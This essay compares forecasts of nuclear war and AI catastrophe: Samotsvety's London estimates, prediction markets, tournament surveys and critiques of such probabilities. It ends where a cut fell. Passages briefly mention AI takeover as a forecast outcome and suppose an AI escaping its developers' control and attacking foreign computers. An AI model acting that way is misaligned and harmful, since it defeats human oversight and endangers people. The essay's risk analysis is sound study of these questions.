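Samotsvety expressed its result as 24 micromorts, a micromort being a one-in-a-million chance of death. For someone with 50 years left to live, this is an expected loss of about ten hours, and the team did not recommend leaving. Individual forecasts ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts, a factor of more than a million. The team dropped the highest and lowest before taking the geometric mean of odds. Including all eight would have lowered the result to 3.1 micromorts, because one forecast was close to zero.

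Scoblic thought the team should have started its chain of probabilities with conventional fighting between Russia and NATO. He was 95% sure that such fighting would come before any nuclear exchange between them, and history offers some guide to how often it breaks out. He gave it a 5% chance of starting within a year and a 25% chance of then turning nuclear, for an annual risk of 1.25%, compared with Samotsvety's 0.8%. He also disputed the team's claim that better ways to defuse a crisis had made the world safer since the Cold War. The hotline it cited dates from 1963, and the United States and Russia had since lost most of their arms control treaties. He would have raised Rodriguez's 0.38% to 0.65% even before the invasion.

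He objected mainly to the second step. An 18% chance that London is hit means an 82% chance that two sides already firing nuclear weapons at each other stop before London is hit, and strategists have argued since the 1950s over whether anyone could stop such a war. London also contains the kind of command and political targets that Russian doctrine names. Scoblic quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that the command's annual exercise "ends the same way every time," by which he meant in global nuclear war.

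Two members of the team replied that their readers would leave early, on triggers they had set in advance, while Scoblic had pictured people fleeing after the first nuclear strikes. He accepted that he had read the question differently. Without that step, the gap shrinks from a factor of 15 to about 5.5, and most of the remaining gap comes from escalation. The two members also pointed out that Rodriguez should have used the geometric mean. Scoblic agreed that this would lower his estimate somewhat, but the change affects only the first step, where the two sides were already close.

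The team rejected Scoblic's suggestion that ignorance about escalation justifies odds of 50/50. It argued that if the possible outcomes are an isolated accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe and a war that reaches cities like London, then total ignorance implies 25% for each. It added that both sides would try hard to avoid a strike on London, because it would probably lead to one on Moscow. Scoblic answered that dividing "contained" into more outcomes could make a war that reaches cities seem as improbable as one wished. He is right, but the same objection applies to his 50/50, which comes from dividing the outcomes into two.

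Later evidence slightly supports the team. In about two-thirds of the answers at the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 workshops, participants judged that a conflict that went nuclear was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use in the region and least likely to reach an American state. But first use included a demonstration blast over the sea, which would be much easier to contain than an exchange between Russia and NATO.

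### October 2022

By autumn Russia was losing ground and its leaders were hinting at using nuclear weapons. In an October update, Samotsvety (2022) gave a 16% chance that Russia would use one in Ukraine within a year. The seven individual forecasts ranged from 0.5% to 42%. If Russia did use one, the team gave a 9.6% chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine within another year, and then a 23% chance that London would be hit within a year of that. The combined probability of all three steps is 0.36%, which covers up to three years rather than one.

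The team ran a similar chain with a month for each step and got 0.02%. It also asked the same people directly for the chance of a nuclear strike on London in October, and they gave 0.066%, more than three times as much for a shorter period. The chain leaves out strikes that begin with a false alarm and have nothing to do with Ukraine, which could explain some of the difference. The rest is probably because long chains tend to produce low answers.

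One forecaster said he was uneasy about the exercise because there was no good base rate and the decision lay with Vladimir Putin. He cited a rule of thumb among forecasters never to go below 5% when an outcome depends on one person. Others remembered that superforecasters had relied too much on base rates before the invasion and underestimated Putin's willingness to gamble.

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in the following year. This outcome favours the forecaster who said 0.5% over the one who said 42%, but only by a likelihood ratio of 1.7 to 1.

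Governments were using numbers like these at the time. The Carnegie Endowment cites journalist Bob Woodward's account that American intelligence saw a 50% chance of Putin ordering tactical nuclear strikes if Ukraine encircled his troops in Kherson. This fear apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Russia withdrew from the city that November before any encirclement, so the estimate can't be checked against what happened.

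People also sometimes misquote forecasts. In its October update, Samotsvety quoted Scoblic as giving a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month. He had given a 5% chance of a conventional war within a year and about a 0.1% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month.

### A million deaths in one year

In October 2024, Samotsvety published seven forecasters' estimates of the chance that each of 16 causes would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. War of any kind came first at 23%, followed by a natural pandemic at 22% and "the unexpected" at 21%. The estimates were 12% for a third world war and 10% for AI, or about 1.3% and 1.05% a year.

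The summary table and the detailed entries disagree in places. For a third world war, the table gives 12%, while the entry lists four answers and gives 15%. For war, the table gives 23% and the entry gives 25%. The table's ranges start at 5% and 18%, lower than any answer in the corresponding entries. Adding these low answers to the entries produces the table's figures, so the table probably includes one more forecaster.

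| Cause | Individual answers | Geometric mean of odds | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third world war | 5%, 10%, 10%, 12%, 40% | 12% | 10% | 15% |
| AI | 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35%, 40% | 10% | 13% | 17% |

With the extra answer included, a third world war ranks above AI only under the averaging method the team chose. It ranks below AI under both the median and the mean. Five or six answers are too few, and these are too far apart, to support a ranking.

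Part of the spread in the AI answers comes from what people counted. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrived, and 20% if it did not:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%

That total includes wars fought with AI. The team's rule was to count an event under every heading it fits, so a war driven by AI counts as both war and AI, and the two percentages cannot be added. Another forecaster was still unsure whether such wars belonged in the AI row. A third reported wavering between 0.2% and 20%.

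The table has no row for nuclear war, which the team listed among the items it would have covered if it had had more energy. The 12% for a third world war is not a substitute, because the forecasters were thinking mainly of a war over Taiwan, which could kill millions without the use of nuclear weapons. A 2008 survey of specialists in global risks, which Rodriguez cites, implies a 0.39% annual chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a million people, or 3.8% over a decade. That is about a third of the figure for a third world war, but the survey asked about the whole period to 2100.

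### What platforms and markets add

On a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 22 cents suggests a probability of 22%. In early March 2026, Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, showed a 22% probability of a nuclear detonation by the end of the year, according to the Daily Dot (2026). Manifold's play-money market *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026* stood at 2%.

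The two markets covered different events. Polymarket's rules, which the data site Struct reproduces, required only that a nuclear weapon "is detonated anywhere in the world", including in a test or by accident. Manifold's required deliberate use in a conflict or attack. If both prices were right, tests and accidents would account for some 20 percentage points, which seems high. Metaculus's professional forecasters put the chance of a Russian test at only about 7% for the rest of 2022, a very tense time. Sentinel (2025), a group of forecasters who scan the news each week for signs of global catastrophe, put the chance of an American test before 2027 at 2.2%. Altcoinlog's *Polymarket Pulls Nuclear Detonation Market as Insider Trading Scrutiny Closes In* (2026) notes that Polymarket's price appeared just after the United States and Israel struck Iran, and that every earlier contract of this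 kind had ended in "No".

| Forecaster and date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 2026 | A state or group uses a nuclear weapon offensively during 2026 | 2% |
| Polymarket, March 2026 | Any nuclear detonation by the end of 2026, tests included | 22% |
| Sentinel, autumn 2025 | The US conducts a "critically" explosive nuclear test before 2027 | 2.2% (range 1% to 5%) |
| Metaculus, October 2024 | War between Russia and NATO by 2035 | About 10% |
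| Metaculus, October 2024 | A third world war by 2050 | 20% |
| Metaculus, October 2024 | AI causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage by 2032 | 25% |
| Metaculus, October 2024 | AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 5% |

The Metaculus figures are those that Samotsvety's members quoted while making their list. In September 2025, Sentinel's *NATO may shoot down Russian jets next time, US gov may shutdown* described the chance of Russian nuclear use within a year as "slightly rising", after a run of drone sightings and talk in Europe of shooting down Russian jets.

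The AI figures agree fairly well with the 2026 expert panel. A 25% chance by 2032 is about 4% a year, close to the 3% to 4% that the panel's forecasts imply for a slightly smaller disaster, and the 5% by 2100 is the same as the panel's. Samotsvety's member added that Metaculus forecasts put half of the risk of such catastrophes by 2035. A 5% risk spread evenly to 2100 is 0.07% a year, but if half of it falls before 2035, the risk over the first decade is about 0.24% a year.

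Polymarket took its contract down within hours of the backlash. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reports critics' warnings that people with secret knowledge of military plans could profit from such bets. Disputes over wording also weaken these markets. Earlier in 2026, traders on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi argued over whether Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl was a "performance". Polymarket ruled that it was, and Kalshi in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). It could be much harder to settle whether a nuclear detonation was deliberate.

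### Betting on one's own death

Markets have a deeper problem with the worst outcomes, because a winning share is worthless to a dead trader. Let p be the chance of the catastrophe, and v the value of a dollar to the trader afterwards, compared with a dollar in a world without it. This v covers the chance of being alive, of the market still paying out and of money still buying anything. A dollar kept in cash is worth 1 − p + pv on average, and a share that pays a dollar after the catastrophe is worth pv. The most a sensible trader would pay for the share is therefore

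pv / (1 − p + pv)

If the true risk is 10% and v is 0.1, the price is 1.1%. If v is zero, the price is zero however large the risk. The formula for the anthropic shadow has the same form, but uses the chance of survival instead of the value of money.

For one small warhead used on a Ukrainian battlefield, v is close to 1 for a trader in New York, so the price can be informative. For a war or an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, v could be far below 1. Points on a website like Metaculus do not solve the problem, because forecasters who always answer "almost zero" will score well until such a disaster happens, and few people would care about their score afterwards.

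On real-money markets, the price of an unlikely event can stay too high, even if everybody would survive the event. Someone who thinks that a 2% price should be 0.2% has to tie up 98 cents until the end of the year to gain two, and could earn more from a savings account.

### Scoring the early steps

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. The Carnegie Endowment argues that nobody can check this for nuclear use, because doing so would require many cases of use and near use, and the only nuclear war was against a country that did not know the weapon existed. In one of its scenarios for a clash between the United States and China, participants' estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis restarted every second, one participant's answers implied such a war after about eleven seconds,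 while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

Estimates of one chance in 100,000 and one in ten billion can reflect a real disagreement, although differences between the tiniest numbers may only be different ways of writing "never". Five steps at 10% each give the first estimate, and five steps at 1% each give the second. Skilled forecasters can tell 10% from 1% on ordinary political questions, so scoring people on the early steps that do happen may partly solve the calibration problem.

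Nuclear alerts, in which a state readies its weapons for launch, are the best candidate. They have happened several times, and the workshop participants expected them early in a crisis. Their answers implied that, if an adversary went on alert, there was a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people would have died in the crisis by then. Forecasters still need to define an alert carefully. Putin announced a higher state of nuclear readiness three days after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began in 2022, but an American official said the next day that the United States had seen no specific change in Russia's nuclear forces.

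Some of Metaculus's 2022 questions also covered early steps toward nuclear war. Its professional forecasters gave a 35% chance that Russia would place nuclear weapons in Belarus by the end of that year, which did not happen. Their Brier score on that question was 0.12, where 0 is perfect. The 0.35% forecast of full-scale war scored almost 0, and a forecast of 0.035% would have too.

A good record of forecasting alerts and border clashes would not test forecasts of the later steps in escalation. Samotsvety and Scoblic nearly agreed on how likely Russia and NATO were to start a nuclear exchange but disagreed about what would follow, and no past case could show which of them was right.

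## Whether the estimates rank one risk above the other

Samotsvety's forecasters ranked a third world war above AI under one method of averaging their answers and below it under two others. Most comparisons between nuclear war and AI are even less reliable, because the two figures come from different studies. Two figures support a ranking only if they cover the same degree of harm and the same period, and come from the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that tournament participants with higher forecasts for AI also tended to have higher forecasts for nuclear weapons. So if pessimists estimate the AI risk and optimists estimate the nuclear risk, the gap between their figures may reflect only their temperaments.

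### The estimates side by side

Two pairs in the table come from outside the 2022 tournament. One is from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 survey of specialists in global risks, and the other is from Toby Ord's own estimates of existential catastrophe over a century. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute list both sets of figures beside the tournament's. Rows that share a letter have the same outcome and period, and the annual figures are calculated as if the risk were constant.

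| Outcome | Period | Respondents | Original figure | Per year | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 2022 to 2050 | 88 superforecasters | 1.83% | 0.065% | A |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity | 2022 to 2050 | 88 superforecasters | 0.73% | 0.026% | A |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 2022 to 2100 | 88 superforecasters | 0.074% | 0.0009% | B |
| AI causes extinction | 2022 to 2100 | 88 superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.005% | B |
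| Nuclear wars cause extinction | 2008 to 2100 | Specialists in global risks | 1% | 0.011% | C |
| AI causes extinction | 2008 to 2100 | Specialists in global risks | 5% | 0.056% | C |
| Nuclear war causes existential catastrophe | To 2120 | Ord | 0.1% | 0.001% | D |
| AI causes existential catastrophe | To 2120 | Ord | 10% | 0.1% | D |
| Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 2022 to 2050 | 13 nuclear experts | 3.4% | 0.12% | E |
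| AI kills a tenth of humanity | 2022 to 2050 | 30 AI experts | 5% | 0.18% | E |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity | 2026 to 2050 | Panel of AI experts | 2% | 0.08% | |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | 2024 to 2045 | 110 nuclear specialists | 5% | 0.25% | |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | 2024 to 2045 | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% | |
| Attack involving a nuclear explosion | 2005 to 2015 | 79 experts | 20% | 2.2% | |
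| Full-scale nuclear war | One year | Hellman | 1% | 1% | |
| Mistaken US or Russian launch | One year | Barrett and colleagues' model | 0.9% | 0.9% | |
| AI causes extinction or lasting disempowerment | 100 years from 2023 | Machine-learning researchers | 5% | 0.05% | |
| AI causes existential catastrophe | 2021 to 2070 | Carlsmith | 5% | 0.1% | |
| AI with dangerous capabilities causes over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2025 to 2030 | 272 experts (mean) | 21.5% | 4.7% | |
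| AI takeover, with or without deaths | One year from late 2026 | Christiano | 10% | 10% | |

Pairs A to D are fair comparisons. Pair E is weaker because its nuclear figure comes from nuclear experts and its AI figure from AI experts. The rows without a letter have no partner, and choosing freely among them can make either risk look larger. Hellman's nuclear estimate of 1% is twenty times the machine-learning researchers' AI estimate of 0.05%, while Christiano's AI estimate of 10% is eleven times the false-alarm model's nuclear estimate of 0.9%.

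### Changing the threshold, the horizon, the people and the average

Forecasters in the tournament estimated both risks at two thresholds and three dates, so their estimates allow the most thorough comparison. This table shows which risk had the higher median estimate and by what factor.

| Outcome and respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies, superforecasters | Nuclear, 50 | Nuclear, 2.5 | Nuclear, 1.9 |
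| A tenth of humanity dies, experts | Nuclear, 2.9 | AI, 1.5 | AI, 1.5 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | Nuclear, 10 | AI, 3 | AI, 5 |
| Extinction, experts | Equal | AI, 9 | AI, 5.5 |

For 2050 and 2100, raising the threshold from the death of a tenth of humanity to extinction reverses the superforecasters' ranking of the two risks, but not the experts'. Extending the horizon past 2030 reverses the experts' ranking at the lower threshold and the superforecasters' ranking for extinction. Only the superforecasters' ranking at the lower threshold stays the same for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the ratio between their two estimates falls from fifty to less than two.

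Severity is also hard to put on a single scale. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population. This is broader than the tournament's similar threshold, which counts only deaths, so mass unemployment could qualify. Widening the worst category from extinction to include lasting disempowerment probably raises the AI estimate more than the nuclear one.

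The choice of respondents changes the AI figure much more than the nuclear figure. For the probability that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100, the AI experts' median was 5.6 times the superforecasters', while the nuclear experts' was only twice theirs. The ranking therefore depends mainly on whose AI estimates one accepts, and AI experts' estimates differ between surveys. The 2022 experts put the yearly AI risk to 2050 at 0.18%, above the nuclear experts' 0.12%. The 2026 panel put it at 0.08%, below the nuclear figure, but at 0.21%, above the nuclear figure, if AI progress is rapid.

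Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions with known answers, so past accuracy does not show which group to believe. Relying on the people who best predicted others' forecasts does not help either. The top fifth of superforecasters by that measure put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, close to the 0.074% that all superforecasters gave for nuclear extinction. But the best predictors gave lower forecasts for every risk, so their nuclear figure was probably lower too.

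Which risk ranks higher can also depend on how the answers are combined, even when the same people judge both risks. Suppose three forecasters put the nuclear risk at 1%, 3% and 5%, and the AI risk at 2%, 4% and 0.1% respectively. The medians are 3% for nuclear war and 2% for AI, but two of the three forecasters rate the AI risk higher. The superforecasters' medians therefore do not prove that most superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI one.

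Means and medians can be far apart. The machine-learning researchers' median was 5% over 100 years and their mean was 14%, or 0.05% and 0.15% a year. Williams and colleagues report a standard deviation of 18.4 percentage points for the 2024 nuclear specialists. A mean and a median cannot differ by more than one standard deviation, so the specialists' mean was at most about 23%, and the quartiles imply that it was at least 6%. Per year, the median of their 110 answers is 0.25% and the mean is between 0.3% and 1.3%.

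In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that means are misleading when a forecast multiplies several steps whose probabilities are uncertain by orders of magnitude. He puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. Even if both estimates are right, the mean can still be the better guide to action. Someone who is 90% sure that a risk is 0.1%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 20%, should bet as though it were about 2%, which is the mean, even though the risk is probably twenty times smaller.

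The estimates therefore rank some pairs of risks but not others. Over periods that reach 2050 or beyond, the superforecasters, the tournament's experts, the 2008 specialists and Ord all rank AI above nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction, mostly by a factor of five or more. The public is an exception, with a median of 2% for each by 2100, but those answers fell enormously when the organisers presented small probabilities differently. The superforecasters put the extinction risk from AI at five times the nuclear risk, and Ord puts it at a hundred times, so they agree on which risk is larger but not on the ratio, although Hadshar remarks that they agree on the ratio too.

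Which risk is more likely to kill a tenth of humanity depends on who is asked. Tournament participants ranked nuclear weapons first for the years before 2031, but they had not yet seen ChatGPT. The 2026 panel's AI estimate for those years, 0.067% a year, is between the superforecasters' nuclear estimate of 0.06% and the nuclear experts' 0.12%.

### Two surveys that contradict each other

A gap between the estimates for the two risks is meaningful only if it is larger than the amount estimates vary when the risk has not obviously changed. Superforecasters have estimated the risk of nuclear catastrophe in two surveys by the same institute. In 2022, a group of 88 gave a 1.83% probability to nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. In 2024, a group of 41 gave a 1% probability to nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people by 2045.

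Any nuclear catastrophe that kills 800 million people also kills at least 10 million, so the 2024 figure, which covers the milder outcome, should be the higher of the two. It is lower even after adjusting for the slightly shorter period, at 0.05% a year compared with 0.065% in 2022. The true mismatch is larger, because not every catastrophe that kills 10 million people would kill a tenth of humanity. If one in five did, the 2022 forecast would imply a yearly risk of 0.33% for the milder outcome, more than six times the 2024 group's estimate.

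Forecasts of smaller nuclear events show a similar drop. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, or about 0.5% a year. In 2024, their median forecasts for a deliberate, a mistaken and an accidental detonation by 2030 added up to 0.65%, or about 0.11% a year, even though these forecasts also count detonations that kill nobody.

Chance could account for part of this. The middle half of the 2024 superforecasters' answers ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%. With that much spread, the median of 41 people could easily have been anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.2%. The upper end of that range would be just about compatible with the 2022 forecast if more than half of the milder catastrophes escalated.

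The tournament's nuclear forecasts show little sign of having been raised by fear of the war in Ukraine, although it ran in 2022, while Russia was losing ground there and hinting at nuclear use. Such fear should have raised forecasts for the next few years most, but the superforecasters' yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe was about the same before and after 2030. Their forecasts of smaller attacks were only slightly higher for the period to the end of 2024 than for the six years after it. Public concern also grew rather than fading. Williams and colleagues cite online polls in which the share of American adults who thought a nuclear war within ten years was at least fairly likely rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024.

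The setting may also have mattered. The 2022 group spent months arguing in teams about ways humanity might die, while the 2024 group filled in questionnaires about nuclear weapons alone. Some people may also have given whatever small number felt right for a remote disaster at both thresholds. The two surveys differ in too many ways to separate these explanations, but each could be true even if the danger itself had not changed.

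If skilled forecasters' estimates of a single risk can shift severalfold between surveys, a twofold or threefold gap between nuclear war and AI in different surveys is almost no evidence of which is greater. A gap within one group is more reliable, since the group's mood and habits affect both estimates. The AI experts' 12% for AI and the nuclear experts' 8% for nuclear weapons by 2100 come from different groups, so they do not show which risk is greater. If the 13 nuclear experts disagreed as widely as the 2024 specialists did, chance alone could have moved their median by a factor of about four in either direction.

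### Whether the AI figures should count at all

Some critics would leave the AI figures out of the comparison. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that such numbers carry no authority unless the forecaster can justify them to a sceptic. They accept forecasting as research but object to governments using the results to restrict people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models. In their view, a democratic state owes a justification to the people such restrictions burden.

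They see only three ways to justify a probability. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, though someone must choose which events are similar. They place forecasts on a spectrum from coin tosses through car accidents to geopolitics, and put extinction from AI beyond the far end. They say none of the events forecasters have compared it with (the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people) bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

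Researchers can also derive a probability from a tested theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. Researchers have no such theory for AI. Attempts to use the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive rest on much weaker assumptions and do not address loss of control.

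That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread in the tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. They also found that the written explanations contained much the same speculation as everyday conversations about superintelligence.

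They argue that a good record on other questions would not make these judgements reliable, because it cannot show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions under the log score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% confident that the first forecaster would score better.

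Those numbers overstate the difficulty. In the calculation, the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all about events on which they would make no error. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under either rule. A tournament on rare accidents or extreme weather could include that many, but it could not show that skill at forecasting such events carries over to AI. The main obstacle is therefore the lack of comparable events.

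Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the AI figures are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. The log score also gives an unlimited penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to raise their estimates. These biases are plausible, but their size is unknown. Where results exist, the tournament's participants underestimated the speed of AI progress.

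### How much of this applies to nuclear war

Nuclear war lies between car accidents and AI on Narayanan and Kapoor's spectrum. Analysts can count false alarms and crises, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what the weapons do. Physics describes the blast and radiation well, and the estimate of how much dust an asteroid would raise relies partly on data from nuclear tests. The theory is weaker for the smoke from burning cities, and no theory predicts what a president would decide after a warning of attack. The estimates also depend on which events are treated as comparable, and the tournament's participants could not agree on that.

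Nuclear specialists also don't agree much more closely than AI experts do. The middle half of the 2024 nuclear specialists' estimates spans a factor of 18, compared with 48 for the AI experts' estimates of extinction. Scouras judges the published probabilities of nuclear war to be "of questionable validity" because they differ so widely and rest on intuition or simple analysis. He has similar doubts about the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to show how close the world is to disaster. The clock's hands have no defined scale, and they were set to the safest time on record in 1991, the year of the coup attempt against Gorbachev.

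Nuclear and AI policies differ most clearly in what they have to assume. Nobody disputes that the warheads exist or that they could kill hundreds of millions of people, so a government can justify a hotline or a safer launch procedure without agreeing on a probability. A government that restricts AI development to prevent a takeover has to rely on a claim about systems that may not exist yet. The criticism therefore does less damage to the case for nuclear policies than to the case for AI policies, even though it weakens the nuclear probabilities almost as much as the AI ones.

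### Using numbers that nobody trusts

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can still be useful to policymakers. Numbers let people track who has been right about AI progress, and they can complement scenario planning and verbal predictions. Hickman is a product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, so she has a professional interest in whether forecasts are useful.

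Narayanan and Kapoor's essay says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. One reader raised a sharper objection, asking how anyone can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Declining to act is also a decision, and it makes sense only if the risk is low enough or the drawbacks of acting are too great.

The implied probability can be worked out. Suppose that a policy costs C a year and cuts the yearly risk of a catastrophe by a fraction r, and that the catastrophe would do damage L. The policy is worth its price if the yearly risk p satisfies

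p > C / (rL)

Counting each death as a loss of $1 million, purely for illustration, makes L $800 trillion for the death of a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people. A $10 billion programme that cut the risk by a tenth would then be worthwhile at any yearly risk above 0.0125%. Every figure in the common table for this outcome, nuclear or AI, is at least twice that. A policy that cost $1 trillion a year and halved the risk would be worthwhile only at a yearly risk above 0.25%, and none of those figures is that high. Someone who shared Christiano's view of a takeover, however, might well think the policy well worth the money.

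A range of estimates can therefore justify a modest programme even when it is far too wide to rank the two risks. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position, recommending policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader's objection is that such policies should also make sense if the risk is high. But whether a costly policy is worthwhile depends on which forecaster the government believes, so it is reasonable to demand a justification for the estimate behind it.

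### Whether nuclear extinction is a million times less likely

Estimates of extinction from nuclear war vary even more than those in the common table. The Forecasting Research Institute lists published estimates ranging from 0.005% to 1.58% over roughly the next century, though some cover broader outcomes than extinction.

Scouras, who does not regard nuclear war as an extinction risk, supports his view with the history of such fears. In 1942, physicists on the American bomb project considered whether an explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and calculated that it could not. In the 1950s people feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, and in the 1970s that the loss of the ozone layer would cause extinction. Later research found fallout to be more limited, and attention moved on to nuclear winter. This record is a reason to doubt the next extinction scenario, but also a reason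 for some humility, since scientists had not expected fallout to be a major effect of the bombs dropped on Japan.

The sceptical essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* puts the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion, around 600,000 times lower than the superforecasters' forecast to 2050 implies. It assumes a yearly chance of nuclear war of about 1%, so nearly all of the difference comes from its low estimate of the chance that a war would leave no survivors. The extinction estimate includes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if food production falls too low, to allow for unknowns.

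A critic in the discussion of the essay called this far too confident for something so hard to model. The author answered that, for the superforecasters to be right, the model would have to miss 99.9998% of the danger. The critic found that unsurprising, arguing that if a program meant to print random digits prints 200 zeros in a row, a bug is vastly more likely than luck.

The critic has the stronger argument. Someone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the superforecasters' figure is correct should put the yearly risk at 3.6 in a hundred million or more, which is 6,000 times the essay's estimate. This does not show that the superforecasters are right, because the essay's estimate would still be much too low if their figure were a hundred times too high.

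Records of past wars do not resolve the matter, because the estimated chance of extinction depends on the curve an analyst fits to them. *Can a war cause human extinction?* discusses a power law, under which the probability of a war falls by the same factor each time the death toll doubles. Fitted to past wars, it gives any new war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people. The alternative is a generalised Pareto distribution, which allows the probability to fall faster among the largest wars and can give a vastly lower chance of extinction. Both curves can fit the data despite this difference, because no war has killed more than a few per cent of humanity.

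Another commenter on the tail-risk essay thinks extinction is the wrong thing to measure. A war that wrecked NATO countries' economies could lead to a lasting dictatorship without killing everyone, and the commenter considers this a much larger danger than extinction. On that view, nuclear war could seriously threaten the long-term future even if its chance of causing extinction is tiny.

If the sceptics are right that nuclear war is far less likely to cause extinction than estimated, the extinction risk from AI is thousands of times the risk from nuclear weapons, or more, rather than five times, unless the AI estimate is inflated in the same way. The comparison between the risks of killing a tenth of humanity would hardly change, because a nuclear war could kill 800 million people and still leave billions alive.

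## How the two risks depend on each other

An AI system could help start a nuclear war, and a nuclear war could stop AI development for decades. Ranking the two risks as separate dangers ignores these links. Two events are dependent if one occurring changes the probability of the other. Writers often call this "correlation", which can mean that people who fear one risk also tend to fear the other, that both risks rise with a shared cause, such as hostility between great powers, or that one risk causes the other. The second and third make the events themselves dependent, but the first may only reflect people's attitudes.

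### People who fear both risks

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that predictions in the 2022 tournament were "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also gave higher estimates, on average, for nuclear weapons and biological threats. The institute's announcement does not include correlation coefficients.

A correlation between forecasters' estimates of the two risks does not show whether they think the risks depend on each other. If one forecaster gives each catastrophe a 1% probability and another gives each 10%, their estimates correlate perfectly, even if both consider the events independent. Forecasters who all expect one catastrophe to set off the other could still produce estimates with no correlation, for example if every one of them gave 4% for nuclear weapons and 2% for AI.

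Temperament could produce the tournament's pattern. One commenter on the announcement notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The commenter also suggests that anxious people see the world as more dangerous, and proposes personality tests to check both guesses. Another commenter worries that people give higher estimates when asked for percentages than when asked for odds such as one in a thousand. Any of these influences would push a person's estimates of both risks in the same direction.

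The pattern does matter to a reader who cannot tell which forecaster to trust. Someone who thinks the two forecasters in the example are equally likely to be right should put each risk at 5.5%. The chance of both catastrophes is then the average of 0.01% and 1%, or about 0.5%, rather than the 0.3% that comes from multiplying 5.5% by itself. A nuclear catastrophe would be ten times as likely if the pessimist were right, so if one happened, the reader should raise their figure for AI to about 9%. The figure would rise because the reader had learned which forecaster was more likely to be right, even though neither event affects the other.

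### Rivalry and poor communication

Great-power rivalry is the most obvious shared cause. The nuclear specialists surveyed in 2024 would roughly double their forecast of a catastrophe if China invaded Taiwan, and triple it if Russia and NATO fought. The same rivalry gives governments a reason to use powerful AI before anyone has tested it properly, and makes them less willing to agree on limits. Kimball (2026) points out in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that armed forces are bringing AI into nuclear operations as other nuclear dangers are growing.

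Poor communication between governments could also raise both risks. The specialists thought that a secure network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the nuclear risk by a quarter. Leaders might need the same network if an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked computers abroad, because the victims could easily mistake this for a deliberate attack. The survey covered only the network's effect on nuclear risk.

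The multipliers that Williams and colleagues report reflect both what an event would cause and what participants would learn from it. The distinction matters a great deal for choosing a policy, but not for estimating the chance that both catastrophes happen, because any reason for changing a forecast counts toward that estimate.

A shared cause has to be strong to make much difference to the chance of both. The tournament's superforecasters put the probability that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, and the probability that AI would do so at 2.13%. Suppose that the rest of the century is equally likely to be hostile or calm, and that hostility triples both risks. The nuclear risk is then 6% in a hostile century and 2% in a calm one, and the AI risk is 3.2% or 1.07%. The chance of both catastrophes is

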